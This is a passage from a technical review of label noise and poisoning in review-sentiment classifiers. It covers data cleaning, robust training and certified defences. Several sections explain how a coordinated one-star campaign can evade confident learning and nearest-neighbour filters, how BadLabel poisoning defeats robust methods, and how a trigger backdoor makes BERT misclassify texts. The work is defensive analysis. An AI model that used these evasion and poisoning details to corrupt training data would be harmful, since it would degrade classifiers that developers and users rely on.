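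On short film-review sentences with 20 percent one-sided label errors, the smaller models had marked 682 sentences as doubtful by the end of training. About 75 percent of these were mislabelled, and the other 170 had correct labels. After GPT-3.5 relabelled all 682, 673 were correct. Another 5,538 sentences stayed in training with their recorded labels, 282 of which were wrong. The selection step therefore missed about thirty times as many errors as GPT-3.5 left in the sentences it relabelled.

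These results probably overstate performance on real reviews. An artificial flip often puts a wrong label on a clear sentence, and that error is easy to correct. Many of the natural IMDB errors were in texts that five people couldn't agree on how to label, so a language model's answer doesn't settle which label is correct.

Replacing every label is riskier than replacing only the doubtful ones. On a task of sorting questions by type, GPT-3.5 was only 61.6 percent accurate without examples, so it would have introduced more errors than the 20 percent the researchers had added. Its mistakes may also follow a pattern that the classifier can learn, as Llama 3's did in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. Newer models than GPT-3.5 would probably make fewer mistakes.

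Yuan and colleagues put the price at under $0.003 per label, about a twentieth of what Mechanical Turk charges. They also give a total of $0.39 for five runs on the questions, which seems too low because it would cover only about 26,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run. The method marked about 900 questions as doubtful in a similar experiment, and that many would leave fewer than 30 tokens per question for the instructions, the examples and the answer.

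Other automatic checkers combine the outputs of several tools. *A majority voting framework for reliable sentiment analysis of product reviews* (Moldovan, 2025) takes each label from a vote among commercial sentiment tools from Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and uses the star rating only if the vote is tied. This removes most of a hostile rater's control over the label. But Moldovan evaluated the resulting classifiers by comparing their output with that of such tools, so a classifier that repeated a mistake shared by the tools would be counted as correct.

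In *Automatically Correcting Noisy Labels for Improving Quality of Training Set*, Khamket and Polpinij (2023) relabelled TripAdvisor hotel reviews with a checker that classifies each sentence of a review and combines the results by vote. They report that relabelling improved the average accuracy and F1 of five kinds of classifier by 20.59 percent. The training sets were small, and between 9 and 33 percent of their labels had been deliberately made wrong, far more than the estimates for IMDB and Amazon. The checker was trained on 1,000 expert-verified reviews, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained directly on those reviews.

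### Remove, relabel or down-weight?

Automatic relabelling can add more errors than it fixes. Judging by the workers' verdicts, accepting the model's suggestion for all 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews would have corrected 173 clearly wrong labels but made 585 right ones wrong. In the Amazon sample, it would have corrected 302 labels and introduced 268 errors. Removing the flagged reviews creates no wrong labels, but it also discards those that were labelled correctly.

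Down-weighting multiplies a review's effect on training by a number below one. At a weight of 0.5, the 173 wrong labels in the IMDB example would do about as much harm as 87 at full weight, and the 585 correct labels would help about as much as 293. Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise when the checker is unreliable, but the wrong labels still have some effect on training.

If the checker is accurate, relabelling doubtful examples is better than removing them because it keeps their text in the training data. When Yuan and colleagues removed the doubtful questions instead of using GPT-3.5's labels for them, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 95.2 percent with 20 percent random errors, and from 95.8 to 79.9 percent with 40 percent one-sided errors.

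*Confident Learning* provides the main evidence from real reviews that removing examples flagged as mislabeled helps. Northcutt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a million Amazon reviews to predict one, three or five stars. Removing about 250,000 flagged reviews raised accuracy from 86.3 to 89.8 percent after 20 passes through the data. The gap was wider after 50 passes, with accuracy at 84.4 percent using all the reviews and about 90 percent without the flagged ones, because the classifier trained on all the reviews had begun to fit the errors.

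However, the researchers had deliberately overrepresented flagged reviews in the training set but not in the test set. Flagged reviews made up about 24 percent of the training set, compared with about 5 percent of the Amazon reviews in the other study. Removing them therefore made the training set more like the test set, which would raise accuracy even if many of the removed labels were right. Removing flagged reviews from an ordinary collection of Amazon reviews would probably raise accuracy much less.

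Cleaning can damage a classifier when it removes correctly labelled reviews that are hard to classify. Sarcastic complaints and favourable reviews that mostly discuss faults are likely to be lost this way. Khamket and Polpinij mention an old warning that exceptions to a general rule can look like wrong labels. If only a few dozen reviews use an unusual style, removing most of them could leave fewer than 25. In Tänzer and colleagues' tests, BERT needed about that many examples of a rare category before it predicted the category at all.

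A developer who cleans the test set in the same way won't notice the damage. Suppose a classifier gets 2,500 of 25,000 test reviews wrong, an accuracy of 90 percent. If the cleaning removes 1,310 reviews on which the classifier disagrees with the label, only 1,190 errors remain among 23,690 reviews, and accuracy rises to 95 percent even though the classifier hasn't changed. It is safer to have people check the flagged test reviews and to keep the hard ones whose labels they confirm.

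### When the wrong labels come from a campaign

A one-star review that insults the film passes every label check described here, including one by a language model, because the label fits the text.

A one-star review that praises the film is easy to catch if it is alone. A campaign of such reviews changes the model that does the checking. Take the earlier example of *The Salt Road*, with 140 positive and 60 negative honest reviews, and suppose that campaigners add favourable texts with one star. Logistic regression with the same invented word weights, and thresholds of 85 and 80 percent, gives these results:

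| Campaign reviews added | Estimated probability that a favourable text about the film is positive | What confident learning flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | The campaign's reviews |
| 100 | 58% | Neither side's favourable texts |
| 2,000 | 7% | The honest favourable reviews |

About 18 campaign reviews are enough to push the estimate below 85 percent, and the method then no longer flags them. Beyond about 560, the model labels praise of this film negative with such high probability that the method flags the honest five-star reviews instead, and removing those would further the campaign's aim. Out-of-sample prediction doesn't prevent this, because each model still trains on about four fifths of the campaign's reviews.

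Nearest-neighbour relabelling can fail in the same way. If the campaign's reviews resemble one another, their neighbours are mostly other campaign reviews with the same label. The method may then relabel an honest favourable review among them as negative, because most of its neighbours are labelled negative. Koh and colleagues exploited this weakness to get poisoned examples past filters that look for isolated points.

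A language model given only the text avoids this problem, since the number of similar reviews doesn't affect its answer. Yuan and colleagues' prompt could bring the problem back, because it includes five similar texts from the same dataset. If those are campaign reviews, the model receives five examples of praise labelled negative.

The following table is an inference from how the methods work, not a result of tests on a real campaign.

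| One-star campaign review | Confident learning, loss or margin | Nearest neighbours | Influence tracing | Language model that sees only the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the film | Misses it | Misses it | May find it, along with honest criticism | Misses it |
| Says something neutral | Usually misses it, since the estimate is near 50% | Depends on the neighbours | May find it if the film's title affects predictions | Catches it if "neutral" is a permitted answer |
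| Praises the film, few similar reviews | Catches it | Usually catches it | May find it | Catches it |
| Praises the film, many similar reviews | Misses it and may flag honest praise | Misses it and may relabel honest praise | May find the group if the developer knows the film | Catches it |

Putting all reviews of a film into the same part when confident learning splits the data should help with the last row. The model that checks those reviews has then not been trained on that film's campaign. In the example, the title therefore has no weight, and the model gives each favourable text an 88 percent probability of being positive, however many copies the campaign has posted. That is above the threshold, so the method flags the one-star versions and does not flag the honest five-star reviews. This split is easy to make if the dataset records which item each review is about. The method still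 does not flag one-star insults.

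## Which training methods reduce the harm of wrong labels?

Data cleaning misses some wrong labels, so developers also use robust training methods, which are designed to work even when some labels are wrong. When the errors are random, stopping training early is the simplest method and gives a pretrained text classifier most of the benefit. More elaborate methods usually add only a few points. Nearly all of these methods make assumptions that fail when the errors are concentrated on one film or product.

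### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Loss correction accounts for the error rates when comparing the model's estimate with the label. Suppose 40 percent of positive reviews are mislabeled as negative, while negative reviews are all labeled correctly. If the model estimates a 70 percent probability that a review is positive, the review should have a positive label with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Forward correction, one form of loss correction, compares the label with this 42 percent instead of the 70 percent.

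Of 100 such reviews, 42 have a positive label and 58 have a negative one. In ordinary training, each positive label pushes the estimate up in proportion to 0.3 and each negative label pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. The totals are 12.6 up and 40.6 down, so the estimate falls towards 42 percent. With forward correction, a positive label still counts for 0.3, because only positive reviews can have one. A negative label counts for only (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.58 = 0.217, because it may well be a mistake. The 58 negative labels then also total 12.6, so the estimate stays at the correct 70 percent.

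Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, tested both this method and backward correction, which changes how much each label counts. In the example, backward correction counts each positive label as 1.67 positive labels minus 0.67 negative ones. Of 100 truly positive reviews, the 60 labeled positive together count as 100 positive labels minus 40 negative ones, which cancels the 40 wrong negative labels. With the right error rates and unlimited data, either correction leads to the same best model as clean labels would.

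A developer rarely knows the error rates, but can estimate them by having people check a sample of labels. Patrini and colleagues also describe a method that needs no clean labels. They train an ordinary network on the noisy labels and find the reviews it rates as most clearly positive. If those reviews are certainly positive, only label errors can keep the network's estimates below 100 percent. An estimate of 60 percent for them therefore implies that 40 percent of positive reviews have the wrong label. The method fails if the network has memorised individual labels, because its estimates then no longer reflect how common the errors are.

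The researchers tested both corrections on IMDB with networks that had no pretraining. They flipped 40 percent of the labels in one class and 5 percent in the other.

| Training | Simple network | LSTM (reads the words in order) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original labels | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Forward correction, true error rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Forward correction, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |
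| Backward correction, true error rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Backward correction, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |

With only 10 percent of the first class's labels flipped, forward correction with estimated noise rates added less than a point. It did not reduce accuracy on the original labels.

A single pair of error rates doesn't help when the errors concentrate on one item. In the earlier example, a set of 25,000 reviews included 200 favourable texts about one film, and 120 of them were labelled negative. If half the reviews are truly positive, that is an error rate of about 1 percent among positive reviews. For a text about the film that should have a 90 percent probability of being positive, the observed share of positive labels is 36 percent. Correcting for a 1 percent error rate raises this to only 36.4 percent, so the classifier still classifies the text as negative. Applying the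 film's 60 percent error rate to every review would be worse, because a group of mostly negative texts about other films, with 30 percent positive labels, would then get an estimate of 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent.

The developer could estimate a separate rate for each item, but that requires checking labels for each one. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) instead describes training a second network to model label errors using the classifier's internal representation of each text, so the error rate can vary from text to text. This suits feature-dependent noise better. However, if texts about one film mostly have negative labels, the method provides no independent evidence of whether the labels are wrong or people disliked the film.

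### Limiting how much one label can count

The usual loss, −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, has no upper limit. A bounded loss does. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is

loss = (1 − p^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. Near q = 0 it behaves like the usual loss, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The table shows how strongly one label pushes on the model under each loss.

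| Probability of the recorded label | Usual loss | Push | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.04 |

Labels that the model finds very unlikely have almost no effect, which helps if most of them are wrong.

According to Yuan and colleagues, some losses tolerate random errors because their values for all possible labels of a text add up to a constant. With two classes and the loss 1 − p, that constant is 1. If L is the loss on the correct label and r is the share of labels flipped at random, the average loss is (1 − r)L + r(1 − L) = r + (1 − 2r)L. When r is below one half, the model with the lowest L also has the lowest average loss on the noisy labels. Generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 only approximates this property,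 but it is easier to train with than 1 − p.

Patrini and colleagues tested another bounded loss, the sigmoid loss, on IMDB. With 40 percent one-sided errors, it raised the simple network's accuracy from 58.1 to 72.8 percent. But it lowered accuracy from 86.7 to 84.3 percent on the original labels, and from 84.6 to 80.2 percent with 10 percent random flips. A bounded loss can therefore reduce accuracy when errors are rare, presumably because it also gives less weight to correct labels on difficult texts.

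Generalised cross-entropy could also strengthen a campaign. In the earlier logistic regression example, 2,000 campaign reviews praised *The Salt Road* but gave it one star, and the estimated probability that a favourable review was positive fell to about 7 percent. At that point, the upward push from the 140 honest positive reviews and the downward push from the campaign are both about 131. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 would reduce the campaign's push only slightly, to 125, but would cut the honest reviews' push to 19, so the estimate would fall further.

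### Training on the labels that fit

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks at once and needs an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If that share is 20 percent and a batch contains 50 texts, each network selects the 40 with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. The networks swap selections because a network that has memorised a wrong label gives that text a low loss and would keep selecting it. The other network started from different random weights, so it may not have memorised the same wrong label.

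The method assumes that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. It also doubles the computation and discards some texts that are correctly labeled but hard to classify.

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SelfMix*, combine this kind of selection with a method of mixing examples. Researchers working on images often average two pictures pixel by pixel, but an average of two words has no meaning. SelfMix averages the numerical summaries that BERT computes for two texts instead. It has four steps:

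1. Train BERT briefly on all the labels.
2. Fit two bell curves to the losses, and erase the labels of texts that probably belong to the high-loss curve.
3. Replace the erased labels with BERT's own predictions, expressed as probabilities.
4. Train on mixtures. For instance, 80 percent of a positive text's summary plus 20 percent of a negative one's gets the label 0.8.

Mixing makes it harder for the model to memorise a wrong label, because the text keeps appearing in new combinations. SelfMix uses one network rather than two. During training, it randomly switches off parts of the network and penalises disagreement between the resulting versions.

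### Does plain fine-tuning do as well?

Qiao and colleagues compared several methods on 45,000 IMDB reviews. The table shows each method's highest accuracy during training and its final accuracy. SCE adds a noise-tolerant term to the usual loss.

| Method | 20% noise, highest | 20% noise, end | 40% noise, highest | 40% noise, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 92.7% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 61.8% |
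| Co-teaching | 92.9% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| SCE | 92.8% | 92.8% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Confident learning | 92.7% | 92.5% | 87.1% | 83.4% |
| SelfMix | 93.3% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 90.1% |

At 40 percent noise, stopping plain BERT's training at the best moment raised accuracy by almost 26 points. Using SelfMix instead added another 2.5 points, while the other methods added less than one point or slightly reduced accuracy. SelfMix helped more with only 5,000 reviews, raising the highest accuracy at 40 percent noise from 80.8 to 86.4 percent.

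These peak figures are slightly optimistic, because finding the best moment in training requires clean test labels. When labels are flipped at random, noisy validation labels are nearly as useful. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of r + (1 − 2r)a, where r is the fraction of labels flipped, so if r is below one half, a more accurate model still scores higher on average.

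Zhu and colleagues stopped training early for every method, using noisy validation labels to decide when. They gave the loss correction the true error rates and co-teaching the true noise level, an advantage real developers wouldn't have. Even so, the best method beat plain BERT by less than 4 points on artificial errors and less than 1.5 points on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines. The benefits became clear only at high noise levels, no method was consistently best, and some did worse than plain BERT. The paper's claim that these methods never improve BERT's peak performance slightly overstates those results.

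Early stopping can also cost some accuracy on ordinary text, as it did for Wallace and colleagues.

Training methods have more room to improve accuracy when label errors depend on the text. With 40 percent of IMDB labels wrong in this way, Yuan and colleagues measured 74.7 percent accuracy for plain BERT, 77.6 percent for co-teaching and 82.4 percent for SelfMix. But some of the apparent gains may come from stopping the plain BERT baseline's training at a poor point, since it scored far below Zhu and colleagues' early-stopped BERT on randomly flipped labels.

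Ye and colleagues found that when the language model Llama 3 had made the labelling errors, co-teaching beat plain fine-tuning in four of seven comparisons and lost in three. They also tested sentences labelled by the relation they express. Expert-written rules had assigned these labels, and about 16 percent were wrong. Plain fine-tuning reached 84.1 percent accuracy on these sentences, while four established methods scored between 79.0 and 82.3 percent. Only the researchers' own method beat plain fine-tuning, with 85.9 percent.

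Yuan and colleagues report only 71.4 percent for plain BERT on what appears to be the same dataset with the same share of wrong labels, and every robust method in their comparison beats that baseline. Their baseline is almost 13 points lower than the other study's, a larger difference than any method's gain on these sentences in either study. How the baseline is trained can therefore determine whether a robust method looks useful.

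### Training against deliberate label flips

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a defense against labels chosen by an attacker. FLORAL flips influential labels during training so that the classifier learns not to depend heavily on any of them.

FLORAL uses a support vector machine, which gives each training text a weight. A text that lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary has a weight of zero, and texts with large weights determine where the boundary runs. Each round of training then works as follows:

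1. Rank the training texts by weight.
2. Take the top 2k texts, choose k of them at random, and flip their recorded labels.
3. Adjust all the weights one step to suit the altered labels.
4. Bring the weights back within their permitted limits, and start the next round from the recorded labels.

For IMDB, the researchers represented each review as 768 numbers produced by RoBERTa. They poisoned the training set by flipping the labels of the most influential reviews, then measured accuracy on test reviews with correct labels.

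| Labels poisoned | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | RoBERTa, highest | RoBERTa, end of training | SVM after nearest-neighbour relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 70.6% |

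FLORAL lost no accuracy on clean labels and beat RoBERTa by about 9 points at the highest poisoning level. But the ordinary SVM stayed within about half a point of FLORAL throughout, so nearly all of that advantage came from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's representations. The comparison with RoBERTa is also fair only if those representations came from a model trained on the poisoned labels. Representations from a model trained on clean labels would contain information that a real developer lacks.

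Nearest-neighbour relabelling, the cleaning method from Paudice and colleagues, made results much worse at high poisoning levels, as one would expect when many of a text's neighbours also have wrong labels.

FLORAL helped more on an artificial dataset of points on a plane. With 25 percent of the labels poisoned, its final accuracy was 76.8 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the ordinary SVM. Bal and colleagues found that it effectively corrected 25 to 35 percent of the initially wrong labels. Their mathematical analysis shows that training settles near a stable solution if it starts close enough to one, but the analysis doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. They acknowledge that the defence may work less well against other attacks. They measured overall accuracy with flipped labels, and didn't test an attack that adds thousands of reviews about one item.

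### When the wrong labels fit first

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested robust training on data where correct labels are no longer the easiest to learn. BadLabel replaces correct labels with the wrong labels to which a network assigns the lowest probability over the course of training. The mislabeled examples tend to lie far from the boundary between classes and close to one another, so a network can learn a group of wrong labels as one pattern.

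The researchers tried 11 established methods on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. Early in training, the network fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and the losses of the two kinds soon became hard to tell apart. These are the highest accuracies with 40 percent of the labels wrong:

| Method | Random flips | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 56.8% |
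| T-Revision (estimates error rates) | 86.8% | 57.2% |
| DivideMix (selection and mixing) | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| ProMix (selection) | 97.0% | 48.4% |
| SOP | 95.6% | 66.3% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 86.7% |

On BadLabel, seven of the 11 methods did worse than ordinary training. A method that works well at one noise level can also fail at the next, as ProMix did after reaching 95.0 percent accuracy with 20 percent BadLabel noise.

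The researchers proposed their own remedy, Robust DivideMix. After a few passes through the data, the wrong labels had low losses, but when the researchers shifted every label slightly in the direction that increased its loss, the losses of wrong labels rose more than those of correct ones. The method uses this difference to pick a small set of probably correct labels to start from. With 40 percent class-conditional noise, a more ordinary kind of error, its highest accuracy was only 86.9 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for the original DivideMix.

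The BadLabel experiments used only images and chose which labels to flip across the whole dataset, but a campaign that posts many similar favourable reviews of one film with one-star ratings could have a comparable effect on that film's reviews. If the classifier quickly learns to associate the film's title with a negative label, the campaign's reviews will have low losses and honest favourable reviews will have high losses, so co-teaching would discard them.

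### Using the item, the account and the date

A developer who knows which item each review is about, who posted it and when can limit a campaign's influence directly. None of the training experiments above tested such limits against a campaign. The estimates below apply them to the example of *The Salt Road*, which has 200 honest reviews and 2,000 campaign reviews that praise the film but give it one star. They are calculated from invented numbers, on the assumption that the weights of other words don't change.

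| Measure | Estimated probability that a favourable new review is positive |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Keep a random 30 of the film's reviews | 7% |
| Keep a random 30 and penalise large weights | 60% |
| Leave out the worst days, which removes 1,900 campaign reviews | 58% |
| Mask the film's title | 85% |

A cap on reviews per item doesn't change the mix, so about 27 of the 30 remaining reviews will come from the campaign. If training runs until the weights stop changing, the title ends up with the same weight as before. A cap helps only when combined with a method that keeps weights near zero unless there is enough evidence to move them. The 60 percent in the table assumes that training adds 5 × weight² to the total loss. Without the cap, the same penalty gives only 9 percent, because it is small compared with the total loss from 2,200 reviews. Instead of discarding reviews, the developer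 can weight each one by 30 ÷ 2,200, which has the same average effect and keeps the full variety of texts.

A cap on reviews per item also discards honest reviews of popular items. In the Metacritic data that Coronado-Blázquez used, a cap of 30 would keep at most about a third of the English reviews. Results from Qiao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could reduce accuracy. With 20 percent noise, the highest accuracy of plain BERT was 92.7 percent with 45,000 IMDB reviews and 88.5 percent with 5,000. Keeping a third of a large dataset should reduce accuracy by less than this 4.2-point drop.

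Leaving out or down-weighting a period works well if the campaign was short and the developer knows its dates. In the example, the 100 campaign reviews that remain still do considerable damage because the film has only 140 honest positive reviews. The method also removes honest reviews from the same days, which may be most of the reviews for a new release.

Per-account limits are weaker. They reduce the influence of someone who rates hundreds of products for money, but a person with many accounts can avoid them, and they don't affect thousands of people who each post once. Down-weighting accounts with no other reviews would have affected most reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II*.

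Masking replaces the title with a neutral phrase such as "this film", both in training and in use, so the classifier can't learn anything about the title. The 2,000 wrong labels stay in the data, but they now affect the estimate for all favourable texts instead of mainly those about one title. If the dataset has about 50,000 other favourable texts, the wrong labels lower that estimate only from 88 to 85 percent.

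Masking a film's title works only if the developer also masks the names of characters, actors and the studio, along with common abbreviations and misspellings. Even then, a distinctive plot detail can identify the film. Masking should remove little useful information if the classifier predicts the text's sentiment, since the title isn't evidence of what the reviewer expressed. A classifier that predicts star ratings does lose useful information, because some films get lower ratings than others.

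Holding out whole items for validation means that no film has reviews in both the training and the validation set. Otherwise, a developer who uses early stopping may stop training when the classifier has best learned to reproduce the campaign's labels, because its agreement with those labels in the validation set keeps rising. With separate films, learning to associate *The Salt Road* with negative labels doesn't improve the validation score. The measured accuracy may fall, but only because memorising titles no longer raises it, and the only real drawback is that the held-out data can't be used for training.

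Like the IMDB test set, this split does not show damage to the classifier's accuracy on texts about films in the training set. A developer who suspects a campaign also needs a few dozen hand-labelled texts about the affected film, kept out of training and scored separately.

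## Can a prediction be guaranteed against a given number of false labels?

A prediction can be guaranteed, but so far only against fairly small numbers of false labels. On images, researchers can prove that a typical prediction would stay the same despite several hundred false labels. On film reviews, the published guarantees are of little use beyond about 100, while a large review bomb adds thousands.

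A certified guarantee is a proof about one prediction. It establishes a number r such that any training set differing from the developer's by at most r examples would have produced the same answer. Because this holds for every possible choice of those examples, the developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker would do. If the data already contain a campaign of r reviews or fewer, the guarantee also means that the classifier would have given the same answer without them.

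A guaranteed prediction can still be wrong. If a classifier misjudges a sarcastic review and would do so whichever few hundred labels were altered, its wrong prediction is guaranteed. A program that answers "positive" to every text is unaffected by any number of false labels, but it is right on only half of a balanced test set. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and whose predictions are guaranteed not to change under up to r alterations. This differs from the ceiling that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated, which limits average loss but does not guarantee any particular prediction.

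### Voting among separately trained classifiers

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data so that each example can influence only one vote. With 1,000 classifiers, the method works like this:

1. Compute a number from each training example by a fixed rule (a hash), and use it to assign the example to one of 1,000 parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding or deleting other examples can't move it.
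2. Train one classifier on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random starting weights, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
3. Give a new text to all 1,000 classifiers and take the answer with the most votes.

Suppose 700 classifiers vote "positive" and 300 vote "negative". An attacker who adds one review changes one part, and at worst that part's classifier switches its vote, making the count 699 to 301. After 199 added reviews, each in a different part, the count is at worst 501 to 499 and the prediction is still "positive". A 200th could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore guaranteed against up to 199 added reviews, or 200 if ties are resolved as "positive".

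Deleting a review also counts as one alteration. Changing a label counts as two in the general proof, because it amounts to deleting one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. If the hash ignores the label, the review stays in the same part, so the change affects only one vote.

The proof doesn't depend on whether a label fits its text. A one-star review counts as one of the 199 alterations whether it insults the film or praises it. The guarantee covers both reviews, although data cleaning misses the insulting one.

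Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn from all the training examples without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. The table shows results for two image datasets, MNIST with 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 with 50,000. The median guarantee is the number of alterations at which certified accuracy falls to 50 percent.

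| Dataset and permitted attack | Parts | Median guarantee | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, add or delete images | 1,200 | 448 | 96% | 77% |
| MNIST, add or delete images | 3,000 | 509 | 93% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, add or delete images | 50 | 9 | 70% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, add or delete images | 250 | 5 | 56% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, change labels | 50 | 25 | 91% | 89% |
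| CIFAR-10, change labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89% | 76% |

No guarantee can exceed half the number of parts, so a large guarantee requires many parts. But more parts leave each classifier fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts made the classifiers so much worse that the guarantee against added images shrank. The label-only version did far better because its classifiers had already learned useful image features from the unlabelled images.

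The label-only version's assumption doesn't hold on a review site, because hostile users also write the texts. A developer could get much of the same benefit by using a language model pretrained on other data to turn each review into numbers, then training only a small classifier on each part. The proof for added reviews would still apply if the campaign hadn't influenced the pretraining data. Levine and Feizi tested only images, so the size of this benefit for reviews is unknown.

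### Random flips before training

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) protects predictions by adding noise to the training labels. In principle, the developer trains a classifier on every possible pattern of label flips and records each classifier's answer. The final answer is the majority vote, where each vote is weighted by how likely its pattern is if each label is flipped with probability q.

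This helps because a few deliberate changes make little difference to labels that are already partly random. If q is 40 percent, a label recorded as positive stays positive 60 percent of the time. If an attacker changes it to negative, it still comes out positive 40 percent of the time. The two sets of noisy labels overlap heavily, so a clear majority under one remains a majority under the other. If the winning answer has a share p of the vote, the prediction holds for r changed labels as long as

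r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q))].

Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive. These are the guarantees the formula gives:

| Winning share of the vote | q = 10% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 labels | 6 labels |
| 99% | 0 labels | 19 labels |
| 99.9999% | 3 labels | 76 labels |

With more noise, a given majority guarantees a prediction against more false labels, but the classifiers get worse and the majorities smaller. When q is 10 percent, a guarantee against 100 false labels requires the losing side's share of the vote to be below about 1 in 10^153, which is far too small to establish by training classifiers and counting their votes.

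Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the counting by using a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a limit on the losing side's share without training on any noisy labels. A slower, more exact calculation guarantees the prediction against about twice as many flips for the same vote.

The method was tested on IMDB reviews, each represented by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from other text. Plain accuracy was about 79 percent, well below BERT's.

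| Labels changed, out of 25,000 | Certified accuracy, q = 1% | Certified accuracy, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 76% |
| 10 | 60% | 70% |
| 50 | 57% | 58% |
| 100 | 54% | 48% |
| 200 | 48% | 33% |
| 300 | 44% | 21% |

At 100 changed labels, 0.4 percent of the training set, the better setting is barely ahead of the program that always answers "positive". The unrounded figures for q = 1% are all whole multiples of 1/102, which suggests that they come from only 102 test reviews. The standard error would then be about 5 points, so even that small lead is doubtful.

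The guarantee also covers only changed labels, not added reviews. On CIFAR-10, where both methods have results for changed labels, the median guarantee was 175 for random flips and 392 for partitioned voting.

### Later guarantees, and what exists for text

The older proof for partitioned voting assumes that a single false label is enough to change a classifier's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each vote, and then the fewest that could change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee with 10 classifiers was 219 changed labels, whereas the older proof could never guarantee more than 5 with that many classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers of the same kind, the median was 173. Both figures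 are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of classifier, so the main gain is having fewer models to train.

A single undivided model did even better in some of these tests, and kept a useful certified accuracy for up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2 percent of the training set. The proofs are exact only for neural networks of infinite width, and they assume that the attacker changes only the labels. The experiments used only images.

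Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of label changes that reverses a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They instead calculate a lower and an upper limit on this number. When a list of labels found by Yang and colleagues does reverse a prediction, the length of the list is an upper limit. A certified guarantee gives a lower limit.

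*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) names two later guarantees for text classifiers, one by Pei and colleagues (2023) based on partitioned voting and one by He and colleagues (2025) based on random changes. Both address backdoors, in which an attacker trains the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a text contains a secret trigger. A film's title can become a similar signal after a review bomb, though it also appears in honest reviews.

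Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, tested partitioned voting with BERT. They used 60,614 short film-review texts and a backdoor that made BERT classify every negative text as positive if it contained the trigger.

| Classifiers | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Texts with the trigger misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 100% |
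| 5 | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| 100 | 87.8% | 16.8% |

The results were almost the same when all the poisoned texts had correct labels. These results are measurements against particular attacks, not guarantees. A unanimous vote among 100 classifiers would guarantee a prediction against 49 added texts, or 50 if the rule for ties favours that prediction.

### Guarantees compared with real campaigns

The IMDB guarantee stops being useful at about 100 changed labels. By comparison, *The Last of Us Part II* had 18,892 English reviews with a score of 0 or 1, though not all of them came from a campaign.

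A much larger dataset would help, though not enough for the largest campaigns. The two-class Amazon dataset has 4 million reviews. If the classifiers usually voted 80 to 20, this is how many parts a developer would need:

| Added reviews to withstand | Parts needed | Amazon reviews per part |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 665 | about 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 6,669 | about 600 |
| 18,892 | 62,975 | about 64 |

An 80 to 20 vote seems plausible with 600 reviews per classifier, since Gupta and Krishna's 100 classifiers had roughly that many each. It is much less certain with 64 reviews per classifier.

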